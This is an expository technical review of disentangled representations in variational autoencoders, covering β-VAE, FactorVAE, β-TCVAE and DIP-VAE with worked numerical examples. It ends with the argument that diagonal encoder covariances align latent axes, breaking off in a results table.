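# Disentangled transformation representations in variational autoencoders, and whether they make learned models more interpretable

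## Images, transformations and latent axes: the background

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learn together. One compresses each item of data into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the item from that list. Since the mid-2010s, many researchers have tried to make each number, or each small group of numbers, control one recognisable change in the data, such as a shift in an object's position or colour. They call such a list a disentangled representation, and many of them expect people to find it easier to interpret than an ordinary one.

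A simple example is a collection of thousands of small images, each showing one heart on a black background. The images differ only in the heart's horizontal position, vertical position, angle, size and hue. These five properties are the collection's factors of variation. Each image consists of 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels, with three colour values per pixel), but someone who knew how to draw the images could specify any of them with five numbers, one for each factor. A transformation is an operation that changes one factor and leaves the others alone, such as turning the heart by 30 degrees. A good code would have a separate variable for each factor.

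Raw pixels have no such controls. Moving the heart three pixels to the right changes values all along its outline, and those same values also change with its size, angle and hue. A disentangling model has to reduce the 12,288 pixel values to something close to the five controls, ideally without labels for any of them.

In *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), Kim and Mnih remarked that disentanglement had no canonical definition. They used one they credited to *Representation Learning* (2012), a widely read review by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, in which a change in one dimension of the code corresponds to a change in one factor, and that dimension is relatively unaffected by changes in the others. They also called this definition simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors. Later work introduced stricter definitions in terms of groups, which are sets of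 transformations that can be combined and undone.

### From the autoencoder to the VAE

An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image x to a latent code z, a list of perhaps ten numbers, and a decoder, which maps z back to an image. Each coordinate of z is a latent axis. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. Because the code is so short, the networks have to exploit regularities the images share, but this does not put the codes into a useful order. Two nearly identical images of hearts may have codes that are far apart, and a point halfway between two codes may decode to a blurred image. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), the paper that introduced the VAE, notes that reconstruction alone was already well known to be insufficient for learning useful representations.

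Their model replaces the single code with a distribution. For each image the encoder outputs two numbers per axis, a mean μ and a variance σ². The model then draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and computes the code on that axis as

z = μ + σε

The decoder turns the sampled code into a distribution over images. For black-and-white images, it outputs the probability that each pixel is white. The code is sampled this way so that all the randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on the networks' weights. The training procedure can then calculate how a small change in μ or σ would have altered the result, and adjust the encoder accordingly.

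The VAE also has a prior, a fixed distribution towards which training pulls the codes. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution on every axis, with the axes independent of one another. For each image x, training maximises

L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the image, also called the approximate posterior; p(z) is the prior; p(x | z) is the decoder's distribution; and E is the average over codes sampled from q.

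The first part, the reconstruction term, is higher when the decoder rebuilds the image more accurately. For black-and-white images, it is the sum over all pixels of the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigned to each pixel's true value. A pixel given a probability of 0.99 lowers the sum by about 0.01, and one given 0.5 lowers it by 0.69. The second part, the KL term, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the encoder's distribution from the prior. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Kingma and Welling showed that L(x) is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the whole model, which is intractable for this kind of decoder. The gap between L(x) and log p(x) equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior, so the bound tightens as the encoder's distribution approaches the posterior.

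Because both distributions are Gaussian, the KL term has a simple formula. One axis contributes

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

and the contributions add up over the axes. Suppose that the encoder places a heart at μ = 1 with σ = 0.5 on the axis that carries horizontal position. The cost is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or about 0.82 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits). Pinning the position down more tightly, with σ = 0.1, raises the cost to 2.31 nats. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 the cost is zero, but an axis with these values for every image carries no information about any of them. Such an axis has collapsed: the model has stopped using it.

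Training therefore makes codes more precise only where this improves the reconstruction term by more than it worsens the KL term. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) describes each axis as a noisy channel whose average KL divergence caps the information it can carry. To carry more, the encoder must spread the means of different images further apart or shrink the variances, and both increase the KL term. The KL term thus pushes the distributions for different images to overlap, so the decoder sometimes receives a code that could have come from either of two images. This ambiguity harms reconstruction least when the two images look alike, which favours codes in which neighbours resemble one another. The β-VAE strengthens this effect by multiplying the KL term by a constant, usually above 1.

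No term in the objective refers to position, angle or colour, and a model could do well on it with axes that each mix several factors. Researchers have to check after training whether the model's axes match the factors.

### Latent traversals

The usual way to find out what an axis encodes is to vary it and compare the decoded images. Burgess and colleagues encoded a seed image, stepped one axis from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their inferred values, and decoded the code at every step. The resulting row of images is called a latent traversal. If a heart moves from left to right along the row and nothing else about it changes, the axis encodes horizontal position. The range makes sense because it covers about 99.7 per cent of a standard normal distribution. Conventions vary, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) steps from −2 to 2 with the other axes set to 0 instead of to values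 from a real image.

In their simplest test, Burgess and colleagues used images of a soft-edged blob on a black canvas that varied only in the blob's horizontal and vertical position. A plain VAE spread these two factors over four latent axes. A small step along one of these axes usually moved the blob slightly and consistently, but at certain points the blob jumped, and near those points the decoder sometimes produced two blobs. The β-VAE used two axes and had neither problem.

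Traversals from larger models are seldom so tidy. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) labels all ten axes of a model it presents as representative, trained on coloured 3D scenes with six known factors. Object size, object shape and viewing angle have one axis each. Floor colour, wall colour and object colour have two each, and the tenth axis is inactive. Hue is circular, and a circle can't be mapped onto a straight line without a cut, which may explain why each colour takes two axes. On flat white shapes, the same method and a supervised model trained for comparison both found axes only for size and the two position coordinates, with none for rotation.

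Kim and Mnih thought traversals were useful for spotting when a model has failed to disentangle, but unsuitable for ranking methods. One row shows how an axis behaves around one image. A fair comparison would require someone to inspect rows for many images, training runs and points during training, and the verdict would still be subjective. They saw no alternative at the time for data without known factors. Researchers label a traversal by interpreting a row of pictures, and they usually already know which factors to look for.

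### The test images

Researchers can check such readings if they made the images themselves. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, a set very like the hearts described above, as a "unit test" of disentanglement. It has 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart), 6 sizes, 40 orientations and a grid of 32 by 32 positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images of 64 by 64 pixels. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor, but all the shapes are white. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) calls dSprites the most commonly used set for quantitative analysis. It also describes variants with randomly coloured shapes, with a noisy background, and with patches of the painting *The Scream* behind the shape.

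The full grid makes the factors statistically independent, which they rarely are in photographs. In the notebook that accompanies Google's *dSprites* (2017), the developers remark that the positions fill a square, which makes a model more likely to discover horizontal and vertical axes. The data therefore helps a model separate the two coordinates. Orientation is harder to learn. The 40 listed values run from 0 to 2π inclusive, so the first and last are the same angle. A square also looks the same after a quarter-turn, and an ellipse after a half-turn, so an image of either shape does not fully determine its orientation.

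*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) adds colour, which dSprites lacks. Its 480,000 images each show a solid object on a floor in front of a wall, and they vary across 10 floor hues, 10 wall hues, 10 object hues, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 orientations between −30 and 30 degrees. This limited range of orientations fits on a line, which makes it easier to represent than the full rotation in dSprites. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) still uses both datasets for its quantitative tests.

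Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, turned by various angles. The added angle is known for each digit, but nobody recorded the writer's own slant or the thickness of the stroke. The dataset therefore tests whether a model can separate one known transformation from a lot of unlabelled variation, which is closer to the situation with real data.

### Early work

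Attempts to separate factors are two decades older than the VAE. Kim and Mnih trace them to a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained an autoencoder with a penalty for any latent dimension that the others could predict.

In *Transforming Auto-encoders*, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) objected to the convolutional networks of the time, which aimed at invariance: the response to a nose should stay the same wherever the nose is. Such a network loses the exact positions it needs to recognise whose face it is. Hinton and his colleagues wanted part of the code to be equivariant, so that when the object moves, the code changes by a corresponding amount. Their network was made of small modules called capsules, each of which output the probability that a visual feature was present and its x and y coordinates. In training, the network received an MNIST digit and the shift to apply. It added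 the shift to the coordinates in every capsule and drew the result, which could match the target only if the coordinates followed the feature's actual position. A network of 30 capsules learned to do this. Replacing the two coordinates with a 3 × 3 matrix extended the method to rotation, scaling and shearing. The experimenters always supplied the transformation, and they argued that this information is often available and makes learning much easier.

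Another drawback of invariance is that information irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of faces, where identity is a nuisance for reading expressions but necessary for recognising people. A representation meant for many tasks should therefore represent both identity and expression, but separately. Bengio and his co-authors made this a general aim of representation learning. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) claims that identifying and separating the underlying factors would almost solve the learning problem, because a new task tends to depend on only a few factors and a learner could use those directly. This argument is about how efficiently machines learn, and does not address whether people can understand the representations.

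In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE to recover from an image the kind of compact description that a graphics program turns into an image, with separate entries for pose, light and shape. Of the code's 200 axes, they reserved one each for the horizontal angle of a face, its elevation and the direction of the light, and left 197 for identity, expression and the rest. The method relied mostly on grouping the training images into batches of 20 in which only one property varied. When elevation varied, for example, they replaced the values on all the other axes with their batch averages before decoding, so that only the elevation axis could account for the differences between the images. The network never saw the true angles, but the training procedure used the make-up of each batch to select which axis to train. After training,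 moving the elevation axis from −15 to 15 with the other 199 fixed tilted the face smoothly. The inferred angles followed the true ones reasonably well, apart from a break in the horizontal angle where the face looks straight ahead.

Kulkarni and colleagues described this code as disentangled and interpretable, and the two words have often been used together since. Burgess and colleagues, for example, call a disentangled representation "factorised and often interpretable". *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) presents the inverse graphics network as a small step towards a human-like understanding of scenes. But calling a code disentangled and calling it interpretable are separate claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a VAE can represent different transformations on different axes, which anyone can test by comparing the codes of images with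 their known factors. The second is that this separation helps people understand the model, for instance by letting them predict what it will do with a new image. Testing the second claim requires people, and the re-rendered faces and plots of angles from 2015 are relevant only to the first.

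## Training objectives that push factors apart

The VAE objective does not reward encoding each factor along its own axis, so the first widely used methods for separating factors without labels changed the objective and left the encoder and decoder unchanged.

### A heavier KL term

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a constant β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

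With β = 1 the model is an ordinary VAE, and a larger β increases the penalty for encoding a factor precisely. In the earlier example of the heart at μ = 1 on the axis for horizontal position, narrowing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 1.49 nats to the KL term. In an ordinary VAE, the narrower distribution therefore improves the overall objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 1.49 nats. The improvement has to exceed 5.96 nats with β = 4 and 89 nats with β = 60.

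A rough calculation shows what this does to the images. Suppose that noise of variance σ² on an axis lowers the reconstruction term by ½aσ², where a is large if the image depends strongly on that axis. For fixed means, the best variance is then

σ² = β / (a + β)

For an axis with a = 99, σ is 0.1 at β = 1, 0.2 at β = 4 and 0.61 at β = 60. At β = 60, a single code could have come from hearts at many neighbouring positions, so the decoder's best output is their average, which looks blurred. Factors that affect few pixels are encoded even less precisely. With a = 1, σ is already 0.71 in the ordinary VAE, and at β = 60 it reaches 0.99, almost the value for a collapsed axis.

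β is the method's only new setting, which Higgins and colleagues counted as an advantage. They proposed choosing it by a search with weakly labelled data or, without labels, by visual inspection. In the second case a person picks the model whose images look best separated, which brings human judgement into a method that otherwise needs none. The choice matters because useful values vary widely between datasets. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017) note in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* that the β-VAE experiments used values from 4 to 250.

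Higgins and colleagues reported that their model beat every baseline on a separation score they had devised. Burgess and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, later acknowledged that the high values of β needed for separation often made the reconstructions worse.

### A KL term with a rising target

To recover the lost detail, Burgess and colleagues replaced the multiplied KL term with a penalty for missing a target:

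E[log p(x | z)] − k |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

Here k is a large constant (they used 1,000), and C is a target, in nats, that rises during training. The penalty is zero only when the KL term equals C, so training raises the KL term when it is below C and lowers it when it is above. For dSprites, C rose steadily from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. For CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, it rose to 50.

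The idea behind the schedule is that when the code can carry only a few nats, they are best used for whatever improves reconstruction most. In dSprites this should be position, because the decoder assigns the true image an extremely low probability if it draws the shape a few pixels off. As C grows, the code can specify position more precisely, until an additional nat improves reconstruction more by encoding another factor, such as size.

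Burgess and colleagues tested this with a simplified model that received the true factors instead of images. It scaled each factor by a learned amount, added noise of a learned strength, and passed the result to a decoder, which drew the shape. The KL term for each factor measured how much of the model's information capacity it used. Below 5 nats, the model used all its capacity for the two position coordinates, split equally, and drew blurred blobs in the right places. It began to encode size at about 6 nats. The drawings had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8.

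This result ranks the factors by how much they contribute to a pixel-by-pixel likelihood. It cannot show that a model would discover the factors unaided, because the experimenters supplied them. The order also depends on the dataset. In images with a coloured background, for instance, the background's hue affects far more pixels than a small object's position.

Burgess and colleagues then trained a real β-VAE with the rising target on a coloured version of dSprites. Five of its ten axes each encoded a single factor (vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape or rotation), three encoded colour, and two were unused. The reconstructions were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. On images of chairs, the traversals changed viewing angle, size and the style of the legs and back, though the researchers acknowledged that the correct axes for chairs are unknown. They presented these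 results as traversals and did not report scores over repeated training runs.

The schedule also adds settings for how far C should rise, how quickly, and how strictly to enforce it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large comparison of these methods, includes the model under the name AnnealedVAE. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) argues that a hand-made schedule is hard to control and may harm separation on other datasets. Its method instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps, to increase the capacity automatically.

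### The three parts of the KL term

Both methods treat the KL term as a single quantity, but its average over a dataset is a sum of three parts with different effects. The derivation uses the distribution of codes over all N images,

q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z | xₙ)

which researchers call the aggregate posterior. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO Surgery*, separated the information that codes carry about images from the rest of the KL term. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, then split the remainder in two. The KL term is an average of log [q(z | x) / p(z)]. Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by q(z), and by the product of the single-axis distributions q(zⱼ), gives

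log [q(z | x) / p(z)] = log [q(z | x) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z)]

The prior is itself a product over the axes, so the last logarithm breaks up into one piece per axis. Averaging over all images and their codes then yields

average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The first part, I(x; z), is the mutual information between image and code, which measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero only if the axes are statistically independent. The last part adds up how far each axis's distribution over the whole dataset is from its prior.

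Consider two axes that each follow a standard normal distribution over the dataset but have a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that they are jointly Gaussian. Neither axis departs from its prior, so the last part is zero. The total correlation is

−½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats

A correlation of 0.4 would give only 0.09 nats and one of 0.95 would give 1.16, so the penalty falls mainly on strong dependence.

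If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same codes become uncorrelated, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and the total correlation drops to zero. But neither axis has a standard normal distribution any more. Their distances from the prior are 0.11 and 0.40 nats, which again add up to 0.51. A β-VAE gives these two parts of the KL term the same weight, so the rotation doesn't change their combined contribution to its objective. An objective with extra weight on total correlation favours the rotated axes.

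β-VAE reconstructions are blurry because the objective penalises mutual information between the image and its code. Hoffman and Johnson point out that this penalty conflicts with the reconstruction term, because a decoder can reproduce an image precisely only if the code nearly identifies it. The mutual information then approaches its maximum of log N, where N is the number of images. For the 737,280 images of dSprites, this maximum is 13.5 nats. A code that identifies the image therefore incurs a penalty of 13.5 nats in an ordinary VAE and 54 in a β-VAE with β = 4. Kim and Mnih attributed the trade-off between separation and reconstruction to this penalty. A higher β helps separate the factors by penalising dependence between the axes, but it also penalises information. Past some value of β, the code holds too little information to recover the factors, so separation is best at an intermediate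 setting.

The same maximum applies to the experiment with the rising target, so the codes could carry at most 13.5 nats of information about a dSprites image. The drawings had the right rotation only at a KL of 23.8 nats, so at least 10 of those nats must have belonged to the other two parts of the KL. The target C is therefore a much looser limit on information than the word "capacity" suggests.

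*Fixing a Broken ELBO* treats the conflict more generally. It derives upper and lower bounds on the mutual information and uses them to plot compression against reconstruction accuracy. It also argues that maximising likelihood does not necessarily produce a good representation.

### Extra weight on total correlation alone

If dependence between axes is the problem and information is worth keeping, an obvious remedy is to raise the penalty on total correlation and leave the rest of the KL term alone. Kim and Mnih did this in FactorVAE, which maximises

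E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

Total correlation now has a weight of 1 + γ, and the other two parts keep a weight of 1. Kim and Mnih doubted that a heavier penalty on information was necessary, because InfoGAN, a generative model from 2016, separates factors by increasing the information between an image and part of its code. They still kept the original penalty, because without it the objective would no longer be a lower bound on the likelihood. Earlier work that dropped it had also found that adding noise to the encoder's input was crucial, which suggested to them that the code needs some limit on its information.

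Total correlation is difficult to compute, because q(z) is an average of as many Gaussians as there are images. Kim and Mnih estimated it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell two kinds of code apart. They encoded a batch of 64 images and sampled a code for each. They then made a set of fake codes by shuffling the values on each axis separately across a batch. Shuffling preserves the distribution of every axis but destroys the links between axes. The discriminator outputs D(z), the probability that a code is real, and the total correlation is approximately the average over real codes of

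log [D(z) / (1 − D(z))]

If the axes are independent, real and shuffled codes have the same distribution, so D(z) is one half everywhere and the estimate is zero. For the pair of axes with correlation 0.8, a perfect discriminator would give 0.51. The VAE trains to reduce this estimate while the discriminator trains to keep it accurate.

The method thus needs an additional network, the discriminator, which had six layers of 1,000 units in these experiments. Its estimates of the total correlation were consistently too low. The true total correlation still fell during training, and fell further for larger γ, so the discriminator did help make the latent dimensions less dependent on one another.

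On dSprites, the best FactorVAE setting (γ = 40) averaged about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's separation score over ten training runs, compared with about 0.73 for the best β-VAE setting (β = 4) at the same reconstruction error. On 3D Shapes, the top average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was 1.5 per cent lower (3,515 against 3,570). Both methods separated out position and size on dSprites but did poorly on orientation, and neither captured shape reliably. Kim and Mnih attributed the failure on shape partly to the Gaussian axes, which are poorly suited to a factor with three discrete values. They also warned that low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, because it is zero when all axes but one collapse.

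Chen and colleagues arrived at an equivalent objective independently and called their model the β-TCVAE:

E[log p(x | z)] − I(x; z) − β KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

Their β corresponds to 1 + γ in FactorVAE. They did without a discriminator and estimated the density of each code from the current minibatch of M images:

log q(z) ≈ log [(1 / NM) Σₘ q(z | xₘ)]

A batch drawn at random would usually lack the image that z came from. That image's Gaussian is large at z while most others are close to zero, so a simple average would be too low. The β-TCVAE always includes that image and uses the factor 1/N to correct for doing so. Its estimate of log q(z) is still too low on average. The total correlation estimate is the difference between this estimate and similar ones for the single axes, so it could be too high or too low. However, the method needs no additional network and no settings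 beyond β.

Chen and colleagues compared the two penalties on dSprites and on synthetic 3D faces. At high values of β, the β-TCVAE separated factors better than the β-VAE and was also a better model of the data. Across settings, with 40 training runs for each, lower average total correlation went with better average separation. This relationship was strong for the β-TCVAE and weaker for the β-VAE, which separated factors less well at the same total correlation. Independence between axes therefore doesn't fully explain the separation. Chen and colleagues attributed the difference to the β-VAE's penalty on information. But when they removed that penalty from the β-TCVAE, performance did not change significantly. The penalty on information seems to do little harm unless β increases its weight.

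Scores varied widely between training runs; half of the β-TCVAE runs scored fairly well, but some of the rest scored poorly. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than the β-VAE on dSprites, the reverse of Kim and Mnih's result. They used fully connected networks for this dataset, where Kim and Mnih had used convolutional ones, and reported that FactorVAE performs badly with fully connected layers. The choice of network and the way of estimating total correlation can evidently matter as much as the objective itself.

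On CelebA, Chen and colleagues identified 15 attributes in the β-TCVAE's traversals, including face width, skin colour and the side of the fringe. Moustache shared an axis with glasses, and smile shared one with shadow. On the chairs, the β-TCVAE had axes for the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs, which they did not find in the β-VAE.

### Penalising the covariance of the codes

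Kumar and colleagues had already tried a simpler penalty in late 2017. They observed that a large β pulls the mean towards 0 and the variance towards 1 for every single image, which makes the code insensitive to its input. Their model, DIP-VAE (for "disentangled inferred prior"), constrains only the codes of the dataset as a whole. If V is the covariance matrix of the codes, it maximises

average L(x) − λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Vᵢⱼ² − λ₂ Σᵢ (Vᵢᵢ − 1)²

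where L(x) is the ordinary VAE objective. The first penalty reduces the covariance between different axes. For the pair with correlation 0.8 it equals 2 × 0.64 × λ₁, or 1.28λ₁. The second keeps each axis's variance near 1, since a model could otherwise reduce the covariances just by shrinking the codes. The training procedure can estimate V from each minibatch, so DIP-VAE needs no discriminator.

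Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence. If z₁ is a standard normal variable and z₂ always equals (z₁² − 1)/√2, both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero. Neither DIP-VAE penalty applies, even though z₁ completely determines z₂. Kim and Mnih noted that DIP-VAE does not constrain the mean or the higher moments, although Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on third-order moments in one set of dSprites experiments.

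The model has two versions. DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance of the encoder's means, which forces every axis to vary from image to image. When there are more axes than factors, this can split one factor across several axes. DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance of the sampled codes, so an unneeded axis can reach a variance of 1 through noise alone. Kumar and colleagues obtained the following results on dSprites using their own separation score, where higher is better.

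| Model | Reconstruction error per pixel | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.0017 | 0.04 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 0.0032 | 0.08 |
| β-VAE, β = 60 | 0.0113 | 0.55 |
| DIP-VAE-I, λ₁ = 10 | 0.0018 | 0.19 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 5 | 0.0023 | 0.22 |
| DIP-VAE-II, λ₁ = 500 | 0.0079 | 0.53 |

Kumar and colleagues claimed that their objective creates no extra conflict between separation and likelihood. The results for the weaker penalties fit this claim, since they raised the score four- or fivefold with little loss of accuracy. But with the strongest penalty, DIP-VAE-II came close to the β-VAE's best score only with a reconstruction error more than four times that of the plain VAE. The β-VAE's error was higher still, at nearly seven times the plain VAE's, and it turned every shape into a hazy blob. The claim holds up better on CelebA, where DIP-VAE-I scored 3.69 with an error of 0.090, while a β-VAE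 with β = 32 scored 3.72 with an error of 0.157. The plain VAE had an error of 0.088 but scored only 0.35.

These figures can't rank DIP-VAE against FactorVAE or the β-TCVAE, because each group used its own score and its own way of measuring reconstruction.

### What recent models build on

Recent models still use these objectives, mostly by adding to them or combining them. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) applies FactorVAE's discriminator to discrete codes, in which each axis takes one of K values instead of a continuous value. *Disentangling Granularity* starts from the β-TCVAE and repeatedly splits its total correlation to isolate the dependence between groups of axes. A model can then treat this dependence differently from the dependence within each group.

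Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, combine the capacity target with the total correlation penalty. Their model, bfVAE, maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C| − γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ))

Setting γ and C to zero in bfVAE gives the β-VAE, and setting β to 1 and C to zero gives FactorVAE. Lang and colleagues report that bfVAE balances separation and reconstruction better overall than five other VAE models on seven image and tabular datasets. Some advantage is expected, since bfVAE includes several of those models as special cases and has more settings to tune. Lang and colleagues recommend a larger C for tabular data, arguing that tables tolerate less compression than images. Neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, so an image model can discard a lot of information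 and still draw a recognisable picture. The columns of a table often have less in common, so the same compression may delete information that no other column contains.

In *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning*, Essalih, Khoufache and colleagues (2026) change the prior instead. They argue that one axis may be too few to represent a factor such as colour. During training, their LBM-VAE sorts the images into clusters and the axes into groups, and gives each combination of cluster and group its own Gaussian prior. On 3D Shapes, one learned group consisted of two axes that both controlled wall hue, and another contained the axes for the object's orientation. A third group still mixed object hue, shape and floor hue.

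Essalih and colleagues compared LBM-VAE with the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE over ten training runs each. On Chen and colleagues' score, which favours one axis per factor, LBM-VAE averaged 0.45, the β-TCVAE 0.31 and the β-VAE 0.27. Adding a penalty called Hausdorff factorised support raised the β-VAE's score to 0.62. This penalty restricts which combinations of axis values can occur, but not how often they occur. LBM-VAE led on a score that lets several axes share a factor, with 0.90 against 0.85 for the β-TCVAE with the added penalty, but scores varied between runs by more than this gap.

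Two features of the comparison favour the new model. Essalih and colleagues allowed at most six groups of axes and used four clusters of images because 3D Shapes has six factors and four object shapes, which someone with unlabelled data would not know. They also fixed β at 6 for both older models, although Kim and Mnih had found that the β-VAE performed best on average on this dataset at β = 24. Essalih and colleagues do not report reconstruction errors, so the better separation may have come with lower image quality.

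## Why latent axes line up with factors, and when they do not

The plain VAE objective doesn't reward separating factors, yet plain VAEs sometimes separate them. This is surprising because the density of the prior, a standard normal distribution, depends only on a code's distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it. Suppose a VAE encodes a heart's horizontal position on one axis and its size on another. Rotating every code by 45 degrees, and adding a step to the decoder that rotates them back, gives a model that draws the same images with the same probabilities. The rotated codes fit the prior equally well, but each axis now changes position and size together.

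Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that if the prior is rotationally symmetric, rotating the latent space changes neither the log-likelihood nor its lower bound. They concluded that likelihood-based methods with such a prior cannot be said to be designed for disentanglement. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, pointed out that the β-VAE objective has the same invariance, so giving the KL term more weight does not remove the symmetry.

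### How a diagonal covariance breaks the symmetry

The proof requires the encoder's distributions to rotate with the codes, which they can't do in an ordinary VAE. The encoder outputs one variance per axis and adds noise to each axis independently, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. With two axes, the likely codes for an image form an ellipse that can be long and narrow but can't tilt. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers chose a diagonal covariance matrix because it is easy to compute, which is why their title includes the words "by accident".

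A linear decoder shows the effect exactly. Let each image be

x = 3z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + noise

where u₁ and u₂ are two patterns of pixels, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other, and the noise has variance 1 in every pixel. A unit step on the first axis changes the image by 3, and a unit step on the second changes it by 1. These numbers are the strengths of the axes. An image therefore pins down z₁ more precisely than z₂. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (originally titled *Unpicking Data at the Seams*), uses the standard formula for this case. The posterior precision on an axis, which is one divided by the variance, equals 1 (from the prior) plus the squared strength divided by the noise variance. The two precisions are 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 1 = 2.

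If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the precisions become a matrix with 6 in both diagonal positions and 4 in both off-diagonal positions. The 4s mean that the uncertainty on one axis depends on the value of the other, which an encoder with a diagonal covariance has no way to express. Its best approximation has a precision of 6 on each axis, and the divergence of this approximation from the exact posterior is

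½ ln[(6 × 6) / (10 × 2)] = ½ ln(36/20) ≈ 0.29 nats

The gap between the VAE objective and the log-likelihood equals this divergence. The rotated model therefore has the same likelihood as the original, but its objective is 0.29 nats lower for every image. A rotation of only 10 degrees lowers the objective by 0.04 nats. Training can raise the objective by realigning the axes, even though the objective has no term for the factors.

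The penalty depends on how much the strengths differ. With strengths of 3 and 2.5, the penalty for a 45-degree turn is only 0.013 nats. If both strengths are 3, both precisions are 10 and the ellipse becomes a circle. A circle has no tilt, so the penalty is zero at every angle and the axes are arbitrary.

Horizontal and vertical position come close to this case. Shifting a round blob by one pixel changes the image by the same amount in any direction, so the diagonal covariance does not favor horizontal and vertical axes over axes rotated by 45 degrees.

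Rolínek and colleagues reached the same conclusion by analysing the image error caused by noise in the code. When the noise is small, fixing the KL term fixes the product of the noise variances, but the model can still vary how the noise is divided between the axes. In the example above, the expected squared error from the noise is 9σ₁² + σ₂². The best division makes the two terms equal, for a total of 6σ₁σ₂. After the 45-degree turn, the squared strength of each axis is 5, the average of 9 and 1, and the lowest possible total is 10σ₁σ₂. The aligned axes give a lower error because the model can put most of the noise on the axis that affects the image least.

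In general, the lowest possible error depends on the product of the strengths. Turning the axes changes this product, which is smallest when the axes' effects on the image are at right angles. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising data, selects its directions in a similar way. It finds the direction in which the data varies most, then the most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA also shares the weakness that it can't distinguish two directions of equal variance from any rotation of the pair.

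### Non-linear decoders

Real decoders are not linear, so a step along a latent axis may have different effects at different codes. But close to any one code, a smooth decoder is approximately linear, and the Jacobian describes its behaviour there. This matrix has one column per latent axis, and each column lists how much every pixel changes for a tiny step along that axis. Rolínek and colleagues fixed the KL term and the reconstruction of the mean codes, then minimised the remaining error, which comes from the encoder's noise. They proved that the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal (at right angles) at every optimum of this problem, and that there are no inferior local optima in which training could get stuck.

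The proof assumes that every axis either has very little noise or has collapsed. Rolínek and colleagues tested this assumption on five datasets by comparing the KL term with a simplified version that is accurate only when the assumption holds. The two stayed within 3 per cent of each other for at least 90 per cent of the training time.

They also trained a β-VAE whose encoder could output a full covariance matrix, so that its ellipses could tilt. If the diagonal form causes the alignment, the alignment should disappear in this model. The table gives the average results on dSprites and on a synthetic dataset made by embedding a square linearly in three dimensions. The separation score is a variant of the one Chen and colleagues introduced.

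| Model | Separation, dSprites (higher is better) | Distance from orthogonality, dSprites (lower is better) | Separation, linear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| VAE, diagonal covariance | 0.21 | 1.08 | not reported |
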